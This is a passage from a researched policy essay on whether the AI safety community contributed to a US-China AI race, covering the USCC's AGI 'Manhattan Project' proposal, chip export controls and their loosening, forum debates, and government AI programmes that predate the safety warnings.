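The USCC explained its reasoning in a chapter of the report, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). It held that whichever country takes the lead in key technologies, especially those that reward the first mover, will tip the balance of power. As evidence of China's ambition, it cited a 2017 government plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, military research, and more than $150 billion of state-led investment in chips since 2014. But in the same chapter, it put the US ahead in advanced chips, computing power and AI models. It quoted industry insiders who thought Chinese generative AI was at least a year behind, and the chairman of Alibaba, who said two years.

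This is decent evidence that China wanted to be strong in AI, but not that it was trying to build AGI. Yet commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). A journalist who went through the 793-page report found only a handful of references to AGI, all in the recommendations. He compared Helberg's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American hawks warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the US. The Soviet Union turned out to have four, while the US had dozens. The journalist also noticed that the commission was shaky on AI itself. For instance, the chapter refers to a model called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed.

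### "We contributed to this"

Larks (2024) posted the news to the Effective Altruism Forum the same day, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. One commenter said they had spent the day crying. They believed that many important people had read Aschenbrenner, that the community had contributed to his influence and ideas, and that the community had been careless and self-important. They doubted he would have written the essay without the community and mentorship from its senior members.

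Another commenter agreed that the essay had probably influenced the commission but denied that the whole community was to blame, because Aschenbrenner's mentors had presumably not hoped for an arms race and most people on the forum opposed one. A harsher critic called the result predictable, for much the same reason Landau-Taylor gave two months later. Someone replied by asking whether the community should have lied about how powerful AI was likely to be. They added that much of the community had avoided speaking publicly about AI's power, so not everyone was equally to blame.

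The argument then moved to Washington. A prominent member of the community had heard that several senior policy people broadly agreed with Aschenbrenner about China, though he gave the rumour only even odds of being true. Others answered that CSET had spent its early years correcting exaggerated claims about Chinese AI. (The same commenters quarrelled over export controls, which some of them saw as a step towards the commission's proposal.)

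One reader looked through the commission's list of witnesses. The only organisation the reader recognised as close to the community was CSET, which gave two testimonies. The reader skimmed both and found no clear argument for or against an arms race, although the tone leaned slightly towards competition.

The commission's chapter mostly supports the reader's impression. Experts close to the community appear in it more often to give reasons to worry less about China's AI than to worry more. The chapter does cite Ngor Luong of CSET to show that Chinese research spending grew by 10 per cent in 2022, faster than planned. But it also cites her and two colleagues to show that most of China's state investment funds fall short of their ambitions, and it relies on CSET for the judgement that a new Huawei chip had improved less than advertised. A footnote quotes Helen Toner, one of CSET's best-known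 researchers, and two co-authors on why a huge Chinese model was less impressive than it looked. A researcher from RAND, a think tank run by CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, gave evidence on quantum computing.

### Did the commissioners get the idea from Aschenbrenner?

The commissioners could have read Aschenbrenner's essay, though none is known to have said that they did. It came out less than six months before their report and made the same comparison to the Manhattan Project. Ivanka Trump shared it on social media, and by August the national-security site Lawfare had published *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), a detailed rebuttal of its timelines. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure such a project, credits Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence into the mainstream, but also says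 that people in Silicon Valley had been discussing it for years.

The best evidence about the proposal's origin comes from commissioner Michael Kuiken, who told Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that he had "put this idea on the table". He said that AGI seemed to be where everyone was heading and that the US had to be the first mover. He had told his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was ahead. He did not mention Aschenbrenner. His account explains why the recommendation has so little to do with the rest of its chapter, since it came from a commissioner and the research was about something else. The hearing behind the chapter took place in February 2024, four months before Aschenbrenner's essay appeared.

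The two proposals also differ in important ways. Aschenbrenner cared most about securing the laboratories, but the commission's list included nothing about that. He wanted a lead partly so that the US could slow down, a reason the commission did not give. He treated a Chinese AGI effort as a future possibility, while Helberg said it had begun. A commissioner who had studied the essay would probably have borrowed more of it, though one who had only heard about it could easily have picked up the slogan.

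The commission also often asked for dramatic measures. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations* describes it as generally hardline on China. In the report that called for a Manhattan Project for AGI, the commission also proposed that Congress end normal trade relations with China and consider banning advanced Chinese humanoid robots. It proposed that the government, alone or with allies, "vertically integrate" in quantum technology, even though no movement had been warning Washington that quantum computers might kill everyone. Helberg advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the US military. AI companies were also already saying publicly that AGI was close.

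The commission would therefore probably have called for a large national AI programme in 2024 even if Aschenbrenner had written nothing. His essay may well have made the commission more likely to aim the programme at AGI and name it after the Manhattan Project, but this is a guess based on timing and vocabulary. Blaming the community also means treating Aschenbrenner's conclusions as the community's own, and many of its members rejected them.

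Kuiken's interview is stronger evidence that the community's warnings failed to dissuade him than that its writing led to the call for a Manhattan Project. When Axios asked him about the danger that humans could lose control of AGI, he agreed that there were "definitely risks along the way" but said, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." The warning had reached him in some form, and he treated it as a problem to deal with during the race. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released an impressive model in early 2025, he said he assumed that China's "best is behind the curtain", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. Nobody can disprove an assumption about what is hidden, so new information was unlikely to change his mind.

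### What became of the proposal

Congress has not created the programme, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted that it often ignores the commission's recommendations. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes AI development as a race but "conspicuously avoids" discussing AGI, according to Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*. The plan supports data centres and energy, but it also calls for investment in research on understanding and controlling AI systems and keeps a government centre for AI standards working on testing, which is more than the commission had asked for.

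The closest thing to a Manhattan Project so far is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, but it does not set out to build AGI. It directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can use AI to make discoveries faster. The mission resembles the commission's proposal mainly in invoking the Manhattan Project.

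The commission's priorities also seem to have changed. The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opens with a proposal for a new agency to enforce export controls and sanctions. The USCC staff paper *Two Loops* (March 2026) still uses the 2024 definition of AGI, but it focuses on the risk that China will gain an advantage by using open AI models throughout its factories, which does not require the best chips.

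In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, the blogger Dubach concludes that by May 2026 most of the essay's forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course, but most of its political prescriptions had not been adopted. The AI companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the government had not used its emergency powers over industry for an AGI project. Washington had even loosened the export controls that Aschenbrenner admired. Dubach calls this verdict provisional because some of the essay's deadlines fall in 2027, 2028 or later.

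## Did support for chip export controls worsen the rivalry with China?

On 7 October 2022, two years before the commission called for a Manhattan Project, the Biden administration barred companies from selling China the best AI chips and the machines that make them. Some people in the AI safety community had argued for part of this policy for years, and two of them had taken jobs in the White House. The evidence that the community had influence is therefore much better here than for Aschenbrenner's essay. It is harder to say whether the policy did harm, because it gave China a reason to move faster but also made that more difficult.

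### What the controls restrict

Stephen Clare, posting as poppinfresh (2022), explained the rules to the Effective Altruism Forum a week after the announcement in *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, drawing on an analysis by Gregory Allen of CSIS. The US government had restricted chips above a certain performance, the software used to design them, advanced chip-making equipment, and the components needed to build that equipment. US citizens could no longer help maintain the most advanced machines in China, and foreign companies that used American products also had to obey the rules. Washington had previously blocked sales of such chips only to China's military, but officials decided that they could not tell military buyers from civilian ones, so they blocked both.

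The controls reversed nearly 30 years of trade policy, according to The Republic of Agora (2025), but Nvidia and other American chip designers kept selling China slightly weaker chips. The US government tightened the rules in 2023 and again in 2024.

### The community's part in them

The best-known account of the community's role is hostile. *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023), an article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, claims that longtermists were "key players" in the decision to impose the controls. (Longtermists think that improving the far future is a moral priority, and many of them work on AI safety.) A second Jacobin article, *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), accuses effective altruist think tanks of using their access to the White House to push a hawkish agenda.

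Much of the record comes from sources other than Jacobin. The think tank CSET wrote to the Commerce Department about export controls on 10 January 2019, the same month Open Philanthropy recommended CSET's founding grant. CSET's *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2019) warned of substantial risks to national and global security if democracies lost their lead in AI.

A year later CSET published *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn, 2020), a brief by Carrick Flynn, who had helped run an Oxford centre on AI governance. Flynn advised against controls on general AI software, which was mostly free online already. He thought chip-making equipment was a far better target. Companies in the US, Japan and the Netherlands made about 94 per cent of it. A single firm produced the most advanced photolithography machines, a few dozen a year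 at $116 million each, and China would struggle to copy or steal them.

Flynn opposed broad controls on chips, at least until equipment controls were in place. He feared that China would respond by making its own chips, as it had when the US stopped Intel from supplying processors for a Chinese supercomputer. Chinese engineers used a local design instead, and the machine was the world's fastest for two years. Hundreds of millions of dollars in sales went to the Chinese chip industry instead of Intel.

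CSET's director, Jason Matheny, gave Congress similar advice. In *Machines, Artificial Intelligence, & the Workforce* (2020), he called for the US and its allies to enforce controls on equipment, and did not ask for controls on chips. His colleague Saif Khan did the same six months later in *Advancing Effective U.S. Policy for Strategic Competition with China* (2021), and also asked senators to look for ways of working with China on AI safety, to "avoid races to the bottom". The three men belonged to one professional circle. Khan co-wrote *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021), a review of the US government's tools for shaping AI, and the report thanks Flynn, Matheny, Muehlhauser and CSET's Helen Toner for their comments.

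In 2021 Khan joined the National Security Council as a director for technology and national security, and Matheny took senior technology posts in the White House. Jacob Davis argues in Jacobin that advising on the controls would have been part of Matheny's job. That is plausible, and more so for Khan, because Matheny left to run RAND a few months before the rules came out. But it is an inference from job titles, which do not show who drafted the rules or whether they would have been weaker without either man. Davis also likens Flynn's brief to Khan's and Matheny's arguments for tighter semiconductor controls, and leaves out Flynn's warning about controlling chips too soon. The 2022 rules restricted chips and equipment on the same day, so the community's published advice matches only part of the policy.

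People outside the AI safety community also wanted chip export controls. Congress had passed a new export-control law in 2018 with votes from both parties, and by March 2020 the Trump administration was reportedly preparing limits on chip-making equipment. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created, recommended such limits too, according to the lawyer Hdeel Abdelhady. Matheny was a member, but Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. Export Compliance Daily's *More Export Controls, CFIUS Resources Needed to Counter China* (2021) reports that former national-security officials urged the Senate to restrict advanced chip equipment, and that members of both parties seemed to agree.

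The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critique of American policy, gives much of the credit for the export controls to believers in "compute governance", the idea of governing AI through control of the chips it runs on. It also points to Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, who tied advanced computing to national security in autumn 2022. Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the US needed as large a lead as possible. Officials justified the rules by saying that China used supercomputers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons and to watch its citizens. Defence officials would have worried about these uses even if they had never heard of superintelligence.

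The community probably improved the design of the controls and perhaps brought them forward, but Washington would very likely have restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in some form anyway. In 2022 Wei Dai, a longtime member of the rationalist forums, was struck by how carefully thought out the rules were compared with other recent federal policies. If he was right, a few well-placed experts may have had a lot of influence.

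### "A declaration of hostility"

People in the community noticed the danger at once. In the comments on poppinfresh's post, Geoffrey Miller, who had taught online classes at a Chinese university, wrote that China would take the rules as a sign that the US considered itself in an AI arms race, and that they seemed likely to make Beijing invest more. A user called aogara expected the controls to slow Chinese AI by a few years. But he also thought they made war more likely and would reduce US influence, since the US can't threaten to cut off chips that China no longer buys.

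The dispute resumed in November 2024, when Larks posted the news of the commission's proposal. Karthik Tadepalli asked whether supporting export controls differed from supporting an arms race. The next day he answered his own question, calling the controls "a declaration of hostility" that forces the two economies apart. He argued that this separation gives each country less to lose from a race and more to gain from winning it. He thought the controls were hard to justify unless a race was already under way or coming, and concluded that AI policy people who backed them must find a race acceptable.

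Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, did not go as far. He had thought at the time that the work on export controls was bad and likely to make a race worse, and he still thought so. He came to expect effective altruists' future AI policy work to do net harm, partly because people in the community had celebrated the controls as a great success, but more because of the collapse of FTX.

The last step in Tadepalli's argument is the weakest. Flynn wanted to keep China dependent on democracies for chips partly to protect human rights, and someone who fears a race might still want one side to fall well behind. Tadepalli's claim about separate economies is plausible but unproven. Clare had noted that the evidence on whether trade prevents war is "surprisingly mixed". Clare also noted that a rising power may be most dangerous when it overtakes its rival, which the controls might delay.

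The strongest argument that chip export controls worsened the rivalry concerns each country's motive to race. In the simple model of racing, keeping chips from China makes China less likely to get ahead and the United States more likely to. That gives Chinese officials more reason to hurry and American officials less. Whether the race speeds up overall depends on whether China can move faster without the chips and whether the United States slows down.

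### Slowing China without speeding up the United States

The same month, in a thread Ben West had started about Aschenbrenner's influence, a pseudonymous user called Dicentra defended CSET. Dicentra remembered it as "very anti-escalatory" and said that people in the community had helped it correct exaggerated claims about Chinese AI to calm fears of a race. Dicentra conceded that the work on export controls was more ambiguous. Some supporters had liked the controls because they set China back without necessarily bringing the United States closer to AGI.

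Habryka replied that the controls were a central example of hawkishness. He said the main motive in everything he had seen written about them was to beat China in AI. He made an exception for Helen Toner and was grateful for her efforts to calm hawks. He also thought many people in AI policy believed that an AI aligned with "China's values" would be about as bad as an uncontrolled AI. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, found that belief unreasonable, since China's values presumably include people existing and mostly having good lives.

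The testimony supports both accounts. Khan asked for cooperation with China on safety, as Dicentra's account suggests. But he presented the controls as a way to sustain American leadership, and in the same speech he asked Congress to "generously fund" American chip factories. Matheny also wanted more chip-making at home. So CSET's package as a whole was meant to help the US go faster, even if the controls alone were not.

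Even the controls alone may do so, because when chips are scarce, every chip that Nvidia cannot sell to China is one that an American company can buy. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that supports the controls, warns that selling to China could leave fewer chips for the United States and everyone else. Dicentra's defence works only if supply can grow to meet demand, and in recent years supply often has not.

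One participant in West's thread recalled that arguments about beating China had been common in the community two to four years earlier, just before ChatGPT. Another comment suggested that people adopted these arguments in Washington, where they had something to lose by saying that AI would be very powerful but that there was no hurry to beat China. If that is right, some advocates were adapting to the rivalry more than creating it.

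### Would a lead in chips help to win a pause?

Some supporters of the controls want to use them as leverage for an agreement to stop building more dangerous AI. A commenter who works on export-control policy argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that China will agree to a pause only if the alternative is a race it is losing, so it would have no reason to sign if the US first let it catch up in chips. The commenter added that the US had already suffered the diplomatic damage from the controls, so lifting them would give away the advantage without winning back China's trust.

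The commenter was answering alesziegler, who had asked why so many people he respected opposed the Trump administration's decision to relax the controls. If superintelligence may be near, alesziegler argued, the world needs an immediate international pause, which requires trust between the US and Chinese governments. He thought the US already had plenty of leverage over China, but that there was very little trust between them. In his view, controls made sense only to someone confident that superintelligence built in a democracy would turn out well, and he didn't have that confidence.

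He later added that an American lead can make an agreement harder for the Americans to accept. China's leaders see the century before 1949 as a time when more advanced powers humiliated their country, and he doubts they would ever sign a treaty that left them permanently behind. The likeliest deal is therefore an equal limit for both countries. That would require the US to give up its whole lead, and the larger the lead, the harder it is to win support for that at home. He suggested that this might be why the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties came only after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. The failure of the Baruch Plan fits this pattern.

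The two arguments are compatible. An American lead in chips makes China more interested in a treaty and the United States less interested, so it helps only if the American government already wants one. Biden's officials never offered to lift the controls in exchange for a pause, and Trump's have shown even less interest. Advocates who supported the controls as leverage were therefore helping officials who had other plans for it. Another commenter gave a more modest reason for keeping the controls: a comfortable lead gives American companies slack that they might use for safety. Aschenbrenner makes the same argument, which depends on the companies choosing to use the slack that way.

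### How large is the lead?

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander (2025), argued that safety rules hardly affect the race, and used chips for comparison. By his count, the United States had ten times as much computing power for AI as China in late 2025, which he thought was worth a lead of one to two years. He estimated that safety laws like those then under discussion might add 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of training a model, which would cut the ratio from 10 to about 9.8.

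Chip policy could change it far more. Alexander based his projections on the Institute for Progress's estimates of how much computing power each country would add during 2026. The last column of the table extends his rule that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, so it is only a rough guide.

| What happens in 2026 | Power the US adds for each unit China adds | Rough lead if this continued |
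|---|---|---|
| Controls hold and smuggling stops | 31 | 1½ to 3 years |
| Controls hold and smuggling continues | 10 | 1 to 2 years |
| The US lets Nvidia sell China its B30A chip | 1.7 | 3 to 6 months |

The B30A is a scaled-down version of Nvidia's best chip that the White House was considering letting the company sell to China. IFP estimated that a training cluster built from B30As would cost a Chinese company about 20 per cent more than an equally powerful one built from the best chips, a difference that state subsidies could easily cover. Under the most generous export scenario, China would end up slightly ahead, according to *Please Do Not Sell B30A Chips to China*, a LessWrong post.

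The figures count only new chips, so the leads in the table would take time to show up in each country's total. The comparison also assumes that computing power decides who has the better model. The most detailed reply to Alexander, *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, accepts his account of chips but disputes other parts of the essay. It argues that safety rules hold companies back more than he estimates, because compliance causes delays that matter much more than lawyers' salaries. It also questions his belief that China is content to follow a year or two behind and win by putting AI into factories and drones. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, says he believes in superintelligence, and the Chinese government can redirect money very quickly once it sees an opportunity. The reply still calls chip embargoes "probably good", even though they help the Chinese chip-maker Huawei.

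Alexander considers three arguments for selling chips. The first is that sales would keep China dependent on American suppliers, but he thinks China will build its own industry whatever happens. The second is that scarcity forces Chinese engineers to become more efficient, but he finds no evidence that their models need less computing power than American ones. The third, which is close to Tadepalli's charge, is that a very large American lead might frighten China into working much harder to catch up. Alexander's answer to this one is weak. He says that anyone who believes it cannot also oppose safety rules on the grounds that they shrink the lead. That may be a problem for Nvidia's allies in Washington, but Tadepalli and alesziegler can accept it because they would not mind a smaller lead.

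Alexander also writes that people who worry about AI safety "actually want to win the race with China", because they would hate for a dictator to control superintelligence. He said he was accepting the idea of a race for the sake of the essay, and many people in the community would reject the claim. Still, critics can fairly cite it, because a leading writer sympathetic to AI safety offers it as a reason to trust the movement.

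### What happened to Chinese chips and models

Flynn's fear that China would make its own chips partly came true. Oxman (2026), who heads a technology trade association, told a House subcommittee that China was narrowing the gap in semiconductors and that Huawei was trying to sell AI chips in the Middle East and Southeast Asia. But China was pursuing self-reliance in chips well before the controls. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) dates China's national chip policy to 2014. The controls probably made that effort more urgent.

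The equipment controls that CSET recommended seem to have held that effort back. *Please Do Not Sell B30A Chips to China* puts American capacity for AI processors at 35 to 38 times China's, or at least 160 times after adjusting for China's higher share of faulty chips. It also reports that China made almost none of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need in 2025. In late 2025 Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, testified that Chinese production still depended on foreign lithography machines (Ball 2025, in *Export Control Loopholes*). These sources all favour strict controls, but their figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the controls simply gave China a chip industry.

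Chinese AI models did better than Chinese chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) acknowledged that the models were catching up, and by December 2026 the best of them were only months behind the American leaders, rather than the one to two years Alexander's rule would predict. Chips may matter less than he thought, or Chinese companies may have compensated with smuggled chips and borrowed methods.

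RAND expected the controls to have a greater effect later. As training clusters grow, China might need 300,000 of Huawei's best chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's, which would take more electricity and engineering. Computing power also limits how many copies of a trained AI a country can run. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported that in 2025 Chinese cloud companies expected a shortage of Nvidia chips to slow the adoption of DeepSeek's next model. Liang has called access to chips his company's biggest obstacle. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a sceptical forum post, now includes a note in which its author concedes that export controls probably do matter.

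This evidence suggests that the controls slowed China somewhat but did not stop it. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that the US cannot prevent the spread of frontier AI with such controls. That is probably right, but a policy can delay a rival without stopping it. None of the evidence shows that Chinese companies would have been further behind if they could have bought as many chips as they liked.

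### Washington loosens the controls

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. He still kept Nvidia's newest chips out of China. The H200 is older than the B30A, so Alexander's figure of 1.7 does not apply to it directly.

Congress moved the other way in April 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a set of export-control bills, according to WiredGov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would make companies verify that AI chips stay where they are allowed to be. Alexander cites a *Washington Examiner* article that traces some of the strongest bills of this kind to effective altruists in Washington. But legislators do not need the community's encouragement to be tough on China. Tracking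 chips could also support a treaty with China, because inspectors would need to know where the large clusters were to check that both countries had paused.

The limited loosening of the controls suggests that the AI safety community was not the main force behind them. Nvidia lobbied for years to sell to China, often arguing that sales would help America win. Once the community's opponents gained influence with the president, they won an exception for one older chip. If the controls had depended mainly on the community, one would expect its opponents to have removed them altogether.

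### Talks between the two governments

Washington and Beijing kept discussing AI after the controls, even if the controls signaled hostility. China attended the Bletchley summit thirteen months later and signed its declaration. In May 2024 the two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva, where Chinese diplomats complained about American restrictions. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

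These were small steps, and the Geneva complaint shows that the controls had become a grievance. The two governments might have gone further without the controls, though they would still have quarreled over Taiwan and trade. Neither has agreed to limit its most advanced models, so the hope that a lead in chips would bring China to an agreement is no better supported than the fear that controls would make talks impossible. By 2026 some foreign-policy analysts were looking elsewhere for a precedent. The Council on Foreign Relations discussion *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* considered the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

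Trump allowed H200 sales to China in return for a share of the revenue, which tested neither theory. Supporters of leverage would have wanted him to offer the chips in return for a Chinese commitment on AI safety, while alesziegler would have preferred that he give them up as a gesture of trust.

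## Would governments have pursued AI advantage anyway?

The most important defence of the AI safety community is that governments did not need its help to want powerful AI. States have always sought technology that makes them richer and better armed, and the American and Chinese governments were paying for AI years before the surge of warnings in 2023. ChatGPT then showed politicians what AI could do. DeepSeek showed Americans that Chinese companies were close behind, and American companies with billions of dollars at stake told the US government that the country had to beat China. On this view, governments would have behaved much the same if the community had stayed silent, but fewer of their advisers would have understood the dangers.

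If governments would have pursued AI advantage anyway, the community's work with them did very little harm and may have done some good. Dates provide a partial test, because a warning cannot have caused a programme that began before it.

### Programmes that came before the warnings

In May 2016 the Chinese government issued an *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, which CSET later translated. Its purpose was largely economic, and officials hoped AI would "cultivate new momentum for economic development".

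Eleven months later, on 26 April 2017, the US deputy defence secretary, Bob Work, created Project Maven to bring machine learning into military intelligence. In the founding memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017), Work wrote that the Pentagon needed AI to "maintain advantages over increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". The immediate aim was to help analysts get through millions of hours of video, using software that could pick out 38 classes of objects, especially for the fight against the Islamic State. *The Pentagon's New Algorithmic-Warfare Team* (Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum, 2017) reported that the team was waiting for Congress to transfer $70 million.

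China's State Council followed on 20 July 2017 with the much better-known New Generation AI Development Plan, which DigiChina published in English within two weeks as *Full Translation* (2017). The government wanted China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an industry worth $150 billion. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) quotes its aim to "firmly seize the strategic initiative" in international competition over AI. The Council also wrote that China lacked "high-end chips", five years before the United States restricted their export to China.

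Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, point out that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) reports that by the summer of 2017 every mid-sized Chinese technology company seemed to want a self-driving car to show off.

These programmes are the best evidence that governments would have pursued AI advantage anyway. They began before CSET opened in January 2019, which is when the community's work with governments started in earnest, so they cannot have been caused by that work. People were already writing about superintelligence, but Work wanted help analysing video and the Chinese planners wanted economic growth.

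The evidence is less clear after 2018. Congress created the National Security Commission on AI that year, and in 2021 the commissioners supported limits on chip-making equipment and called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and more federal money for research. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the commission as "stacked with industry insiders". But CSET's Jason Matheny was also a member, so the commission's report can't show what Washington would have done without people close to the AI safety community.

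The AI safety community may have influenced even government AI programmes that began before the public warnings of 2023. In February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT, the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* said the department had to work at "the speed and scale necessary to preserve military advantage". The department's budget requests for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, by Transformer's count. But during the Biden presidency, Open Philanthropy was funding CSET, RAND and the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies.

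The early programmes also had limited aims. Maven was a tool for sorting video, and the Chinese plans were mostly about industry. These programmes make it very likely that both states would have sought an advantage in AI without the community, but they don't show that either would have tried to be first to AGI.

In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up, according to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. Landau-Taylor describes how the AI safety community's warnings had helped to inspire OpenAI's founders, so the community may have influenced governments through the companies as well as through its own advice. But the episode suggests that talk of AGI was not very persuasive before the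 technology had impressed many people.

### What ChatGPT and DeepSeek changed

ChatGPT's success explains much of the timing. Politicians who had never read a think tank's report could try ChatGPT for themselves. Transformer reports that senior Biden officials became more concerned about AGI after its release, and that three ideas spread through policy circles: AGI was coming soon, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. By January 2025, senior Biden officials were privately telling Axios reporters that they had judged every move by whether it would "keep China from beating us to the AI punch" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025).

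ChatGPT could have convinced officials that AI was advancing fast, but the idea that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others for good came from people who had been writing about it for years. They include the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* is a founding text of the AI safety community. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites both Bostrom and Aschenbrenner for the claim that whoever builds AGI first might take over the world. So although ChatGPT probably determined when officials started to worry, the community's writing helped to make them worry about a rival building AGI first.

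But many politicians didn't need to believe in superintelligence to want an AI advantage. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses the Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight and finds a shared "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies promote the country's values and interests by building AI. One speaker warned senators against adopting the Chinese approach to regulation.

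Dario Amodei's Senate testimony in July 2023 shows how hard it can be to separate the safety community's influence from the AI industry's, since he led an AI company that he had founded out of concern for AI safety. He warned of "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years, and also argued that pausing American AI development would only hand power to adversaries.

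In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model about as good as OpenAI's o1. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* says training cost $6 million, compared with roughly $100 million for American competitors, but adds that DeepSeek's total development costs were probably much higher. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that DeepSeek had used the H800, a chip Nvidia developed for the Chinese market to comply with the export controls.

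DeepSeek released R1 on the day President Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The release cannot have been the reason, because Trump had promised during the campaign to repeal the order on his first day, as Responsible Statecraft reported at the time. A week later David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, cited R1 as evidence that Trump had been right to revoke the order, which gave the administration a new justification for a decision it had already made.

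DeepSeek's R1 probably had more effect on what came later. In the simple model of racing, it raised p, the chance that a rival gets ahead. Chinese models had already been catching up. During 2024, the gap between the best American and Chinese models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3. But few politicians follow benchmarks, and R1 was front-page news. In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" and argued that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation". DeepSeek would have frightened Washington even if no one had warned about losing control of AI.

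### How companies sold the race

In April 2026, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors released *When the Chips Are Down*, a study of how the technology industry has used the story of a race with China. They traced who told the story and which policies it served. A co-author's companion article in Transformer compares advertisements, company submissions and testimony to Congress with the speakers' contracts, investments and links to officials.

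The story turns out to be very flexible:

| When | Who invoked China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook | Freedom to innovate in areas such as facial recognition |
| Early 2020s | Palantir and Scale AI | More Pentagon spending on AI |
| 2024 | The investors Andreessen Horowitz | The defeat of California's safety bill, SB 1047 |
| 2024 onwards | Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Tighter export controls on chips |
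| 2025 | Nvidia | Looser export controls on chips |
| 2025 | OpenAI | Faster data-centre building and looser copyright rules |

OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan and used it to support every proposal. Palantir won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion while it was urging the department to spend more on AI, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. When companies use the same threat to argue for opposite policies, it is reasonable to suspect that at least some of them chose the policy first and then cited the threat to justify it.

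This kind of study can show who told the story and who stood to gain, but not how much officials would have done without hearing that story. Responsible Statecraft reports that the investor Marc Andreessen says policymakers stop talking about regulation and start talking about beating the Chinese once he brings up China, though he has an obvious interest in seeming persuasive. Shakeel Hashim, who co-wrote the study, argues more cautiously that experienced lobbyists keep talking about China because they can see that it works.

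Hashim also edits Transformer, whose main funder is Open Philanthropy, and Ó hÉigeartaigh participates in the AI safety community, so they may find it comfortable to blame industry. To their credit, the Transformer article lists Open Philanthropy, CSET and RAND among the groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking.

Officials did not need companies to give them the idea of pursuing an AI advantage either. In their review of academic and policy writing about an "AI cold war", He and Heeks found that the story came largely from state actors and policy commentators who saw AI as vital to national security. They list commercial interests as one of several things that critics say the story serves.

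The change of president provides the best evidence for the defence. Several of Trump's officials did not believe AGI was near, and one adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". If the community's warnings had been sustaining the race, we would expect it to have faded when people who rejected those warnings took charge. Instead, their AI Action Plan opened by declaring a race for global dominance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Trump, in a report from September 2026, proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" while playing down calls for a slowdown.

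The meaning of winning did change. Biden's officials had restricted China's chips to keep it from reaching AGI first, whereas Sacks preferred to sell chips abroad because he wanted the world to run on American technology. Officials still aimed to beat China without the belief in AGI, but they began to loosen the chip restrictions that had followed from that belief.

### Was China racing to AGI?

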